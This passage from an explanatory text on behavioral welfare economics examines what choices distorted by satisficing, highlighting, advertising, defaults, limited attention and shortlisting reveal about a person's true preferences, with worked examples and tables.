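The options above Z must also be in order O and those below it in the reverse of O. Rubinstein and Salant call Z the O-single trough of such an ordering. Four of the six orderings of a, b and c qualify: a, b, c; a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, b, a. Monday's ordering, c, a, b, doesn't qualify, because the options below c are in alphabetical order instead of the reverse. With ten options, 512 of the 3.6 million orderings qualify, because choosing which of the other nine options go above Z determines the whole ordering.

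According to Proposition 2, a data set is D_NR-consistent if and only if Z is the O-single trough of every observed ordering and ≻_NR contains no cycle. When the data set is consistent, the candidates are exactly the orderings that extend ≻_NR.

The condition on cycles is needed because orderings that are acceptable separately may conflict. Both a, c, b and b, c, a have the right shape, but one implies that a passed the threshold while b failed, and the other implies the reverse. Moving the threshold up and down a single welfare ordering can't produce both.

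When both conditions hold, any ordering that extends ≻_NR explains the data. On each occasion, the ordering ranks every option displayed above Z over every option displayed below Z, so a threshold can separate the two groups. Z may fall on either side of the threshold without changing what the person displays.

For this reason, an observer can never learn where Z belongs in the welfare ordering. The person reaches Z only if everything before it on the menu has failed, and then takes it whether or not it is good enough, because it is the last option. Their choice never depends on how good Z is, so moving Z anywhere else in a candidate ordering gives another candidate ordering. With ten options, at least ten candidate orderings always remain. An observer of the recruiter without recall can't tell whether the last person interviewed was the best applicant or the worst.

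An observer also learns less about the other options under the no-recall rule. Rubinstein and Salant (2006) define satisficing with this rule and show that such a person chooses as if all satisfactory options were equally good and all unsatisfactory options equally bad. The person takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Each observed ordering therefore divides the options other than Z into a better group and a worse group, without ranking the options within either group. With ten options, an observer needs at least eight different orderings to rank the nine options other than Z. Under perfect recall, a single ordering can be enough to rank all ten.

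### How the candidates compare

The following table gives the candidates after a single observed ordering, with alphabetical presentation.

| Displayed ordering | Candidates, perfect recall | Candidates, no recall |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | all six | all six |
| a, c, b | a, c, b; c, a, b | a, b, c; a, c, b; c, a, b |
| b, a, c | b, a, c | none |
| b, c, a | b, c, a; c, b, a | b, a, c; b, c, a; c, b, a |
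| c, a, b | c, a, b | none |
| c, b, a | c, b, a | all six |

Friday's ordering is a, c, b. Under perfect recall, b is in the lower tail, so a and c are both better than b, and the possible welfare orderings are a, c, b and c, a, b. Under no recall, the observer learns only that a was satisfactory and b was not, so a is better than b but c could rank anywhere. This adds a, b, c as a possible welfare ordering. Someone with that ordering who finds only a satisfactory would choose c from {b, c} under no recall, because they see c last, but would go back to b under perfect recall.

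The difference between perfect recall and no recall is greatest for c, b, a. If the person has perfect recall, they had to reject a and b to reach c, and then preferred b to a, so the observer knows the whole ranking. If they have no recall, they may have rejected everything and taken whatever came last, so the observer learns nothing about what they like.

In every row where both rules fit, the perfect-recall candidates are also no-recall candidates. This holds for any number of options and observations. Suppose a ≻_NR b. Then some observed ordering ranks a above Z and Z above b. Since b comes before Z in O but ranks below it, b can't be in the upper tail. It must be in the lower tail, with a above it, so a ≻_PR b. Perfect recall therefore settles every comparison that the no-recall rule settles, and in the same way, so any ordering that extends ≻_PR also extends ≻_NR.

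The no-recall set is larger because of how the person chooses among unsatisfactory options. With perfect recall they use their own ranking, which then shows in their choices, but without recall they use only the order of presentation. D_NR is not more permissive than D_PR, since someone with the welfare ordering c, a, b can display c, a, b under perfect recall but not under no recall, and the reverse is true of c, b, a.

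Each rule can also fit data that refute the other. The Monday and Friday data fit only perfect recall. A person who displays a, c, b on one occasion and c, b, a on another fits only no recall, because perfect recall would require a to be better than b and b to be better than a. If both rules fit and the observer doesn't know which one the person follows, keeping both rules' candidates leaves the whole no-recall set. The observer then can't rank the last option at all, even though perfect recall alone might have determined its rank.

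## When the observer knows which frame was in force

A website usually has a record of which products it highlighted when a customer made a choice, and an employer knows which default it set. The data set Λ leaves such records out. Rubinstein and Salant therefore also describe an extended data set, in which each observed ordering comes with its frame:

Λ = {(≻_f, f)}.

To use the records, the observer needs a more detailed theory of distortion. The theory specifies D(≻, f), the set of orderings that someone with the welfare ordering ≻ might display in frame f. An ordering ≻ is a candidate for the welfare ordering if ≻_f ∈ D(≻, f) for every pair (f, ≻_f) in the data.

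When the observer knows which frame was in force for each observation, a welfare ordering remains a candidate only if it produces each observed ordering in the frame where the person displayed it. Without that knowledge, it only has to be able to produce each one in some frame. Knowing the frames can therefore shrink the candidate set but never enlarge it. With known frames, seeing the same ordering again in a different frame can also be informative.

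### Highlighting

Suppose a website shows some products in a special colour, or a grocer puts some next to the till. The frame f is the set of highlighted options. In Rubinstein and Salant's model, highlighting gives an option a bonus, which may be large, small or zero but never negative. A highlighted option can therefore overtake a better one, but an option without highlighting can't overtake anything:

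D_H(≻, f) = {≻_f : b ≻ a and a ≻_f b implies a ∈ f}.

Suppose the person ranks a above b when a is not highlighted. If b were truly better, the person would have ranked a above it without a bonus, which the model rules out. So a is truly better than b, whether or not b had a bonus. Rubinstein and Salant write a ≻_H b if at least one observation has this form, and the candidates for the true ordering are exactly the orderings that extend ≻_H.

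We have just shown that every candidate extends ≻_H. Conversely, every ordering that extends ≻_H is a candidate. Suppose such an ordering ranks b above a, but a overtakes b in some frame. If a were not highlighted in that frame, a ≻_H b would hold and the ordering would rank a above b. So a must have been highlighted, as D_H requires.

For example, a customer ranks the options a, b, c when the site highlights only a, and c, a, b when it highlights only c. On the page that highlights a, the customer ranks b above c, neither of which gets a bonus, so b is better than c. We can't infer anything from a's first place there, because the bonus may explain it. Likewise, on the page that highlights c, the customer ranks a above b, so a is better than b. The welfare ordering must be a, b, c.

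The same two orderings reveal less if the observer doesn't know what the site highlighted:

| What the observer knows about the highlighting | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Which product the site highlighted each time | a, b, c |
| That the site highlighted one product each time | a, b, c; a, c, b |
| Nothing, so it may have covered every product | all six |

In the middle row, the site might have highlighted b when the customer displayed the ranking a, b, c. The highlighting may have moved b above c, so the observer can't tell which of the two is better.

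Wrong records can be worse than missing ones. If the observer swaps the two pages by mistake, a seems to beat c without a bonus on one page, and c seems to beat a without a bonus on the other. No ordering is consistent with both, so the observer would reject the highlighting model even though it is correct.

Benkert and Netzer treat incomplete records in general. Their observer knows only that the frame was one of several, and keeps a welfare ordering if at least one of those frames could have produced the behaviour. This observer may never know whether the data are complete. Suppose a person who truly prefers a would choose a under some of those frames and b under others, while a person who truly prefers b would always choose b. However many times the observer has seen b, the next choice could still be a.

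### Advertising

The highlighting model uses only the order of the options. Rubinstein and Salant's advertising model also uses how much better one option is than another. Let u(x) be a positive number measuring how good product x is for the person, and i(x) the number of advertisements for x that the person has seen. The person ranks products by i(x)u(x) instead of u(x).

Suppose someone sees three advertisements for a and one for b, and still chooses b. Then u(b) > 3u(a), so b is more than three times as good as a on this scale. If they choose a instead, the observer learns only that 3u(a) > u(b), and either product could be better.

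Each frame adds inequalities of this kind. A welfare ordering is a candidate if some positive values of u agree with it and satisfy all the inequalities at once. Here is an example with two frames:

| Advertisements for a, b, c | Displayed ordering | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 3 | c, b, a | 3u(c) > u(b) > 3u(a) |
| 9, 1, 3 | a, c, b | 9u(a) > 3u(c) > u(b) |

The top row implies that u(b) > 3u(a) and u(c) > u(a). The bottom row implies that u(c) < 3u(a). Together these give

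u(b) > 3u(a) > u(c) > u(a),

so the only candidate is b, c, a. The person ranked c above b both times, but b is better. The data could also have refuted the model. If the person had ranked a above b after two advertisements for a and one for b, then u(b) would have to be below 2u(a) and above 3u(a).

The conclusion about b and c depends on the assumption that advertising multiplies value. Suppose each advertisement instead adds one unit, much as the default added a fixed amount in Salant and Rubinstein's model. If a, b and c are truly worth 1, 4 and 5, their apparent values are 4, 5 and 8 in the frame with three advertisements for a, and 10, 5 and 8 in the frame with nine. These values produce the orderings in the table, but c is better than b. An observer who assumes multiplication gets this comparison wrong and can't detect the error from the data, because the inequalities still have a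 solution.

The other two comparisons are safer because both formulas imply that b and c are better than a. The person ranked b above a after seeing fewer advertisements for b than for a, and ranked c above a after seeing equally many for each. The multiplicative formula is also implausible for products with no advertisements, since it gives them a value of zero however good they are.

### One choice from each person

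These models need a whole ranking from the same person in each frame. Companies and governments often see each person choose only once, in one frame, so they can't observe whether anyone is inconsistent. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, ask what such data reveal about a population choosing between two options in two frames. They make four assumptions:

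1. The frame does not affect which option a person prefers.
2. The frame a person faces is unrelated to how that person would choose in either frame. Random assignment guarantees this.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

In their hypothetical example, 40% of customers let an internet company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out to refuse. By assumption 4, anyone who would opt in would also stay in under the opt-out policy, so 40% of customers share their data under both policies. Likewise, the 35% who opt out would not have opted in. The remaining 25% follow the default.

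By assumption 3, the 75% who choose consistently reveal their preferences, and 40/75, or about 53%, of them prefer to share. If p₀ is the share of people who choose an option when the frame works against it, and p₁ the share who choose it when the frame favours it, the general formula is

p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁).

The reasoning resembles the rule for highlighting. Someone who rejects the default has chosen an option that had no help from the frame.

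Goldin and Reck can therefore calculate a single figure for the share of consistent choosers who prefer sharing, even though they can't tell whether a particular person who took the default is a consistent chooser. For all customers, they can only say that the share is between 40% and 65%, because the 25% who follow the default might all prefer sharing, or none of them might.

Without assumption 4, the range is much wider. Some customers might do the opposite of whatever the default suggests, opting in under one policy and out under the other. Up to 35% of customers could do this, since that is how many opt out. The proportion of customers who prefer sharing could then be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

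Goldin and Reck apply the method to a large American health care and insurance firm that began enrolling new employees automatically in its 401(k) pension plan in April 1998. The share of new employees who enrolled rose from 49.1% before the change to 85.9% after it. Under the four assumptions, 63.2% of employees would make the same choice under either policy, and 77.7% of these prefer to enrol. Among all employees, the share who prefer to enrol is between 49.1% and 85.9%. Without assumption 4, the data show only that this share is at least 35.0%.

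To narrow the range, they need an assumption about the employees who follow the default. They compare several:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of them who prefer to enrol | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| They have the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay band, age group, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
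| They follow the default because too little is at stake to justify the effort of choosing | 56.1% | 69.2% |

The assumption that consistent and inconsistent choosers have the same preferences looks doubtful. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment. All three estimates still imply that most employees prefer to enrol.

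Researchers can also learn about people who follow the default by making it easier to resist. Suppose simpler privacy forms raise the share of customers who opt in from 40% to 45% and lower the share who stay in under the opt-out policy from 65% to 50%. Consistent choosers then rise from 75% to 95% of customers, a gain of 20 percentage points. Customers who consistently share their data account for 5 of those points, so a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer sharing. This inference requires that the forms change how people choose without changing what they prefer.

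Assumption 3 fails if another bias affects choices in both frames. An employee who gives too much weight to having money now may refuse to enrol under either policy, and Goldin and Reck would count the refusal as a preference. They found that reluctance to enrol was most common in groups whose members often left the firm within two years, before they gained the right to keep the employer's contributions. Staying out could be sensible for these employees, but the finding doesn't rule out that some were also short-sighted.

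### Choosing the best frame

Some policymakers want to know people's preferences so that they can choose a frame that helps people act on them. A nudge tries to improve choices by changing the frame without removing any options. The University of Zurich's *Nudging Does Not Necessarily Improve Decisions* gives the example of a salad bar near the entrance to a cafeteria. Benkert and Netzer ask when a regulator could work out which frame is best for a person, if the regulator knows the distorting mechanism and can observe that person in every frame.

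In the assumed model, a welfare ordering and a frame together produce exactly one displayed ordering, and every welfare ordering has at least one frame that leaves it undistorted. A frame is optimal if, for every menu and every welfare ordering that the observed choices haven't ruled out, it leads to a choice at least as good by that ordering as any other frame would.

In their model of limited search, a search engine shows two of four products on its first page and the other two on its second. The person takes the best available product on the first page, and looks at the second only if nothing on the first is available. Suppose the person's welfare ordering, from best to worst, is c, a, b, d. If a and b are on the first page, the person's choices follow the ordering a, b, c, d. A regulator who knows the layout can infer that a is better than b and c is better than d, which leaves six possible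 welfare orderings.

With a and d on the first page, the person displays the ranking a, d, c, b, so a is also better than d, and c is better than b. Four candidate rankings remain, and all of them have a and c as the best two products. The regulator should put these two on the first page. The person will then choose correctly from every menu, although the regulator still doesn't know whether a is better than c.

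The regulator fails if the person instead satisfices with perfect recall and always finds the best two products good enough. As we saw earlier, no order of presentation reveals which of those two is better, so the regulator can't tell which to put first.

Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will reveal an optimal frame if and only if the same data would also reveal the whole welfare ordering. Suppose two welfare orderings lead to the same behaviour in every frame. Each has a frame that leaves it undistorted, so an optimal frame would have to leave both undistorted. But then people with different orderings would behave differently in that frame, which contradicts the supposition. The regulator may be able to stop collecting data before learning the whole ordering, as in the search example, but only where further data could have revealed that ordering.

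For some mechanisms, the regulator can't even establish that one frame is worse than another. This happens when applying a frame to an already distorted ordering gives the same result as applying it to the original:

d(d(≻, f₁), f₂) = d(≻, f₂),

where d(≻, f) is the one ordering that the person displays. Benkert and Netzer call this the frame-cancellation property. Someone whose welfare ordering really was the one displayed under f₁ would then behave exactly like the person under observation, in every frame. The regulator can never exclude that welfare ordering, and for it f₁ is a perfect frame. The same argument protects every other frame. Satisficing with a fixed number of good enough options has this property, with or without recall. So does always taking the default from a pair of options.

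Where the regulator can find an optimal frame, the number of observations it needs varies greatly. In the limited search model, two frames are enough unless the first page holds exactly half the products and that number is odd, in which case the regulator may need three. For other mechanisms with m options, it might need as many as m! − 1 frames, which is 23 for four options and 3,628,799 for ten.

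Uncertainty about the mechanism can make the problem unsolvable again. Suppose a person chooses a in one frame and b in another. One theory holds that people choose the better option in the first frame and the worse option in the second. A rival theory reverses the roles of the frames. Either theory alone would let the regulator identify the better option from a single choice. But a is better under the first theory and b is better under the rival, so a regulator who considers both theories possible can't tell which option is better, even after seeing the same choices again.

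## Choosers who overlook or pre-screen options

So far the person has displayed a complete ordering in each frame. Often, though, an observer has only one choice from each menu, with no change of frame, and even these choices conflict. Here is an example:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| {x, y} | x |
| {y, z} | y |
| {x, z} | z |
| {x, y, z} | x |

The choices from the three pairs form a cycle, so no ordering fits them and the observer can't construct Λ. Kenneth May first observed cycles like this in a 1954 experiment, and researchers have since found them in many other settings.

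A person with a stable welfare ordering may choose inconsistently because they don't apply it to the whole menu. They compare only the options in a consideration set, written Γ(A) for menu A, and choose the best of these. The method works as before, except that D(≻) is now the set of choice functions that someone with the welfare ordering ≻ could produce, and ≻ is a candidate if one of these functions fits all the observed choices.

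The observer sees the choices but not Γ. If Γ were unrestricted, any preference ordering would be consistent with the choices, because the person might consider only the option they choose. A useful mechanism therefore has to restrict how the consideration set changes from one menu to another.

### Limited attention

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option the person does not consider leaves the consideration set unchanged:

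if a ∉ Γ(A), then Γ(A \ {a}) = Γ(A),

where A \ {a} is the menu A without a. They call a Γ with this property an attention filter.

Someone who has never heard of a computer, and doesn't suspect that they are missing anything, won't notice when the shop stops selling it. The condition also holds for a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results, since deleting an item from the second page doesn't change the first. It even holds for people who decide rationally what is worth inspecting. If they inspected only a and b when c and d were also available, losing d gives them no reason to start inspecting c. The condition can fail if the menu conveys information, as it did in the restaurant that served snails and frog's legs.

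In the example, the person takes x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z}. If they had ignored y on the full menu, removing it would have left their consideration set unchanged, and they would still have taken x. So they must have considered y and chosen x over it, which means x is better than y.

In general, a is better than b if the person takes a from some menu but takes something else once b is gone. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that the observer can infer only these comparisons and those that follow from them by transitivity. In the example, the only such comparison is x above y, because removing z from the full menu leaves the choice at x, and removing the rejected option from a pair can't change the choice. The candidates are therefore the three orderings with x above y: (x, y, z), (x, z, y) and (z, x, y).

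The position of z in the ranking remains open because the choice of z from {x, z} has more than one explanation. One shopper might rank x above y and y above z, but find x only through a link on y's page. When y is unavailable, this shopper sees only z and takes it. Another might rank z above x and x above y, but overlook z whenever y is on the menu. This shopper takes z from {x, z} because it is the better option. Both shoppers would make all four choices in the table.

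### Overwhelming choice

Juan Sebastian Lleras, working with the same three economists, proposed a different condition in 2017. A product that catches a shopper's eye on a crowded shelf should also catch it when there are fewer products around it. Formally, if menu B is part of menu A and contains a, then

a ∈ Γ(A) implies a ∈ Γ(B).

A Γ with this property is a competition filter, and the mechanism is known as overwhelming choice. Unlike an attention filter, a competition filter allows a shopper who faces too many products to overlook both b and c, and then notice b once c has sold out.

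The person in the example takes x from {x, y, z}, so they consider x there. By the new condition, they also consider x when choosing from {x, z}. Since they take z, z must be better than x.

The two mechanisms thus lead to different conclusions when a person switches from x to z after y is removed. Under limited attention, the switch shows that they had considered y. Under overwhelming choice, it shows that they had overlooked z on the full menu, and they may never have looked at y.

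We can infer only that the person prefers z to x. They take x from {x, y} but may have overlooked y, and they take y from {y, z} but may have overlooked z. Their preference could therefore be any of the three orderings with z above x: (y, z, x), (z, y, x) and (z, x, y).

### Shortlisting

Some people narrow down a menu deliberately. In the rational shortlist method, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti introduced in 2007, the person applies two relations in turn, ≻₁ and ≻₂. They first drop every option that another option on the menu beats under ≻₁. They then take the option that no other survivor beats under ≻₂:

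C(A) = M₂(M₁(A)),

where C(A) is the choice from menu A and Mᵢ(B) contains the options in B that nothing else in B beats under ≻ᵢ. Both relations must be asymmetric, meaning that a and b can't each beat the other, but they need not rank every pair or be transitive. For welfare analysis, the observer treats ≻₂ as the person's preference and ≻₁ as a screening rule.

Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a hypothetical economics department at Maryland that has too many job candidates to consider. It asks other departments to recommend their best students, so it ignores anyone from Michigan whom Michigan rates below another available Michigan student. Suppose y and z are both from Michigan, which rates y higher, and x is from elsewhere. Maryland would rank them z, x, y, from best to worst, if it considered all three. When all three are available, Maryland ignores z because y is available, and takes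 x over y. When only y and z are available, it ignores z again and takes y. It takes z from {x, z} and x from {x, y}, so its choices match the table.

Any other shortlister with these choices must have z ≻₂ x and y ≻₁ z. Whatever the person takes must have survived the screening. They take x from the full menu, so neither y nor z can eliminate x, and they take z from {x, z}, so x can't eliminate z. Both x and z therefore survive when they are the only options, and the choice of z shows that z ≻₂ x. In the full menu, z would beat x if it survived, so something must eliminate it. Only y can, so y ≻₁ z.

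The only other comparison that ≻₁ might contain is x ≻₁ y, which gives two cases:

- If x does not eliminate y, the person takes x over y in the second stage, so x ≻₂ y. The relation ≻₂ may rank y and z either way or not at all, which gives three possibilities.
- If x eliminates y, the data say nothing about how ≻₂ treats x and y or y and z. There are three possibilities for each pair, and so nine in total.

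### Counting the instances

Özgür Akgün and Georgios Gerasimou analyse the same four choices in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*. They list every instance of each mechanism that is compatible with the choices. An instance is one preference plus a consideration set for each menu or, for shortlisting, a pair of relations. They find 11 instances of limited attention, 6 of overwhelming choice and 12 of shortlisting. The table sorts the instances by the preference they contain.

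| Preference | Limited attention | Overwhelming choice | Shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| x, z, y | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| y, x, z | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y, z, x | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| z, x, y | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| z, y, x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| not a complete ordering | – | – | 8 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 12 |

The list confirms both derivations. Every instance of limited attention has x above y, and every instance of overwhelming choice has z above x. The number of instances doesn't measure how likely an ordering is. The ordering x, y, z has six because the observer can't tell whether the person noticed some options they would have rejected anyway. If the person considered all three options on the full menu, they may or may not have noticed the rejected option in {x, y} and in {y, z}, which gives four instances. If they overlooked z on the full menu, the attention filter requires them to consider both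 options in {x, y}, so only {y, z} is uncertain, which gives two more.

In eight of the shortlisting instances, ≻₂ leaves some pair unranked or forms a cycle, so it can't be a welfare ordering. The other four instances contain the same three orderings as overwhelming choice. Shortlisting is a special case of overwhelming choice, because an option that survives screening on a large menu also survives it on a smaller one.

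If both relations must be transitive, only the Maryland instance remains. Transitivity makes the screening rule an attention filter as well, because whatever eliminates an option also eliminates everything that option would have eliminated, so removing an eliminated option brings nothing back. The conclusions from both attention mechanisms then hold, and the observer learns the full ordering, with z better than x and x better than y.

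The mechanisms also differ in how easily data can refute them. Both attention mechanisms can explain all 24 choice functions on three options, so the observer needs more than three options to test them. Three are enough to refute shortlisting, because anyone who takes x from both {x, y} and {x, z} must also take x from {x, y, z}, since neither rival eliminates x, and x either eliminates or outranks each of them. Shortlisting therefore can't explain someone who chooses camera A over B and over C but switches to B when all three are on offer. Limited attention can, but the observer learns only that B is better than C, which was already clear from the ratings and megapixels.

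### Why consistent choices identify nothing

The four choices in the example are informative only because they conflict. In *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models*, Mikhail Freer and Hassan Nosratabadi prove that for a broad class of models, including all three mechanisms, choices that fit an ordering identify no preference.

Suppose the person takes x whenever it is available, and y from {y, z}. Under rational choice, their welfare ordering is x, y, z. But they may have considered only the option they took from each menu, and all three mechanisms allow this:

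- **Limited attention:** the options they ignored are the ones they did not take. Removing one of these leaves the choice unchanged, by property α, and so leaves the consideration set unchanged too.
- **Overwhelming choice:** the only option they considered is the one they took. By property α, they also take it, and so consider it, on any smaller menu that contains it.
- **Shortlisting:** they may have used the ordering x, y, z as the screening rule ≻₁, which leaves one survivor on every menu.

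In each case the filter alone determines the choice, so the welfare ordering could be any of the six. Rational choice theory avoids this problem only by assuming that the person considers every option.

The general theorem depends on two properties of a model. A pivot is an option whose removal from some menu changes the choice in every instance of the model that fits the data.

1. The observer can infer that a is better than something only if the person took a from a menu that contained a pivot.
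2. If the data say nothing about which options are worse than a, adding choices from menus without a does not help.

For any model with both properties, the observer can infer that a is better than some other option only if a was on both menus in some violation of WARP. For limited attention, overwhelming choice and the general form of shortlisting, a must also be one of the two conflicting choices. In the example, the only violation is that the person takes z from {x, z} but x from {x, y, z}, so an observer who assumes any of these three mechanisms cannot conclude that y is better than anything.

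Some inconsistent choices are uninformative too. Without the choice from the full menu, the example still contains a cycle, but no two of the remaining menus share two options, so the choices don't violate WARP. The observer then knows that the person doesn't always choose the best option on the menu, but can't infer which of any two options the person prefers.

### The payment-plan experiment

To measure how much this matters in practice, Freer and Nosratabadi used data from an experiment that Yuta Inoue and Koji Shirai ran with 113 students at Waseda University in Japan. The options were ten plans for paying out 2,400 yen, about $16, in instalments over five months. One plan paid 800 yen each after one, three and five months, and another paid 500 yen after one month and 1,900 after five. Each student chose from the same 20 menus of two to eight plans.

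Ten plans make 45 pairs, so the 63% average under rational choice is about 28 pairs. The 2% under shortlisting with transitive relations, the best of the standard two-stage models, is about one pair. More than 90% of the students made choices that fit limited attention, and the same was true of overwhelming choice, so poor fit doesn't explain why the models did badly.

Each average covers only the students whose choices fit that model, so the averages describe different groups. About a third of the students never violated WARP. The high average for rational choice comes from these students, but the two-stage models could identify nothing about their preferences. Leaving them out would raise the 2%, but only to about 5% at most.

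The average rose to about 20% (17–21%, depending on the model) under the further assumption that a person considers at least two options on every menu. Almost as many students fit the models as before.

If a person always considers at least two options, they must consider both options in a pair, so every choice from a pair reveals a preference. Choices from larger menus give partial information. If the person takes x from {x, y, z}, then x is better than y or better than z. If they also take y from {y, z}, then y is better than z, so x is better than z in either case.

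The increase was about the same for every model, including one with no restriction on Γ except the minimum of two. Nearly all the information about welfare therefore came from this minimum, and very little came from the conditions that distinguish limited attention, overwhelming choice and shortlisting.

### Attention floors

*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi 2022; published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* in 2026) studies higher minimums on the number of options a person considers, called attention floors. With a floor of k, the person considers at least k options, or the whole menu if it has fewer than k. A floor of one is ordinary limited attention. In the payment-plan experiment, no menu had more than eight plans, so a floor of eight means the person considers every plan, which is rational choice.

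They also simulated 1,000 people choosing at random, to see how easily choices could fit each floor by luck. The results below are from the working paper.

| Attention floor | Students who fit | Random choosers who fit | Average share of comparisons identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% | about 2% |
| 2 | 99% | 46% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 24% | 35% |
| 4 | 69% | 1% | 44% |
| 8 | 34% | 0% | 63% |

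Raising the floor from one to two barely worsens the fit. With a floor of one, the data settled no comparisons for 63% of the students. With a floor of two, they settled at least five for every student and nine on average. The assumption also becomes much easier to refute, since fewer than half of the random choosers fit it. Higher floors settle more comparisons, but the assumption fits fewer students as the floor rises.

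Anyone who makes the four choices in the example does not fit a floor of two. Under that floor, they would have to consider both options in each pair, so x would be better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. No welfare ordering satisfies all three, so the candidate set is empty.

Consistent choices fit every assumed floor on the number of plans considered, whether the student compared all the plans or looked at only one, so a good fit does not show that the floor is correct. If a student glanced at one plan in a pair and took it, an observer who assumes a floor of two would wrongly infer a preference for it over the other. The observer can't detect this mistake from the choices alone. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest using other evidence, such as eye-tracking or records of what people view online, to find out what the person considered. Variation in prices can also help to separate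 preference from inattention.

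## How much the answer changes with the assumed mechanism

The person displays the ordering c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. The table shows which welfare orderings could produce both under different assumptions about the mechanism. Rubinstein and Salant give the answers for rational choice and for satisficing in alphabetical order. The other answers are worked out here from the published definitions.

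| Assumed mechanism | Candidates | Better of a and c |
|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | none | – |
| Satisficing with perfect recall, considering a, then b, then c | c, a, b | c |
| Satisficing with perfect recall, considering c, then b, then a | a, c, b | a |
| Satisficing without recall, considering a, then b, then c | none | – |
| Satisficing without recall, considering b, then a, then c | a, b, c; a, c, b; c, a, b | open |
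| Small assessment errors | c, a, b; a, c, b | open |
| Highlighting of c on Mondays and nothing on Fridays | a, c, b | a |
| Highlighting of a on Fridays and nothing on Mondays | c, a, b | c |
| Limited attention, with different options noticed each day | all six | open |

With perfect recall and alphabetical order, c must be better than a because the person passes over a to reach c on Mondays. Suppose instead that the person considers c, then b, then a. On Fridays they take a from the full menu, so neither c nor b is good enough that day, and a is better than both. They also take c from {b, c} on Fridays, and since neither is good enough, c must be better than b. The welfare ordering is therefore a, c, b. Monday's choices also fit this ordering if a and c are both good enough on Mondays and the person stops at c. Regardless of when the person considers b, the only candidate ordering is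 c, a, b if they consider a before c, and a, c, b if they consider c before a.

Satisficing without recall can't explain Monday's choices if the person considers the options in alphabetical order, but it can if they consider b, then a, then c. On Mondays no option is good enough, so they take the last one they see. On Fridays they take a from {a, c} without going on to c, so a is good enough. They pass over b to take a from {a, b}, so b is not good enough. Therefore a is better than b, but c could rank anywhere relative to them.

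As we saw earlier, small assessment errors settle only that b is last.

If a shop highlights c on Mondays and nothing on Fridays, Friday's ordering is undistorted and must be the welfare ordering. If it instead highlights a on Fridays and nothing on Mondays, Monday's ordering must be the welfare ordering.

If the assumed mechanism is limited attention, overwhelming choice or shortlisting, choices that fit a single ordering reveal no preference. Each day's choices fit an ordering, so if the person may consider different options on different days, the observer can't rule out any preference ordering.

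Swapping the letters a and c turns Monday's ordering into Friday's and vice versa, so the data set stays the same. A mechanism that affects all options alike, as small assessment errors do, therefore can't favour either a or c. Every row with a winner relies on a fact that isn't in the data set, such as which option the person considers first or which one the shop highlighted.

### Looser models, rival models and wrong details

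Choosing a more permissive model than necessary costs information, but it doesn't exclude the true ordering. Rubinstein and Salant define a model of large mistakes in which a person may reverse two options that are far apart, provided that they also reverse everything in between:

D_M(≻) = {≻_f : if x ≻ y ≻ z and z ≻_f x, then z ≻_f y ≻_f x}.

Every report that small assessment errors could produce is also possible under D_M. In the party example, where the reports were Left, Centre, Right and Centre, Right, Left, small errors left only the ranking C, L, R. The large mistakes that D_M also allows add two more. Someone whose true ranking is L, R, C could swap the last two parties to give the first report and reverse the whole ranking to give the second. Someone whose true ranking is R, C, L could reverse it to give the first report and swap the top two parties to give the second. The three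 possible rankings don't all agree about any pair of parties, so the observer can no longer tell which of any two parties the person prefers.

Assuming a different model can reverse the conclusion. An observer who attributes the Monday and Friday choices to alphabetical satisficing concludes that c is better than a, while one who attributes them to highlighting on Mondays concludes that a is better than c.

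This also happens with the four choices used earlier to compare the attention models: x from {x, y}, y from {y, z}, z from {x, z} and x from {x, y, z}. An observer who assumes overwhelming choice has to conclude that z is better than x. Another observer might assume that the person usually picks the best option but sometimes slips, and look for the ordering that requires the fewest slips. That ordering is x, y, z, which explains every choice except z from {x, z}. Every other ordering requires at least two slips. The second observer therefore concludes that x is better than z, and treats the choice of z from {x, z}, which the first observer relied on, as a mistake.

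Getting one detail of the right model wrong can be just as misleading. Suppose the observer knows that the person satisfices with perfect recall, but thinks they read the list from the top when they actually read it from the bottom. The observer will conclude that c is better than a when a is better, and the Monday and Friday choices will be consistent with that conclusion.

More data might expose the mistake. On a day when all three options are good enough, someone who reads from the top displays the ordering a, b, c, and someone who reads from the bottom displays c, b, a. If the person also displays the Monday and Friday orderings, either of these rules out the other reading direction. But the observer may never see such a day.

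### Why fit can't choose between the survivors

Suppose that day is a Wednesday, and the person displays a, b, c. The observer can now rule out reading from the bottom, but small assessment errors still fit. They even give a definite answer, because a is two places above c in Wednesday's ordering and so must be better than c. The two surviving mechanisms now disagree outright:

| Mechanism | Only candidate | Everything a person with that welfare ordering could display |
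|---|---|---|
| Satisficing with perfect recall, alphabetical order | c, a, b | c, a, b; a, c, b; a, b, c |
| Small assessment errors | a, c, b | c, a, b; a, c, b; a, b, c |

The last column is the same in both rows. A satisficer who prefers c to a and an error-prone maximiser who prefers a to c can display exactly the same orderings, however long the observer watches. Both mechanisms fit perfectly, and assuming either one identifies the person's whole ranking, so the observer can't choose between them on fit or precision.

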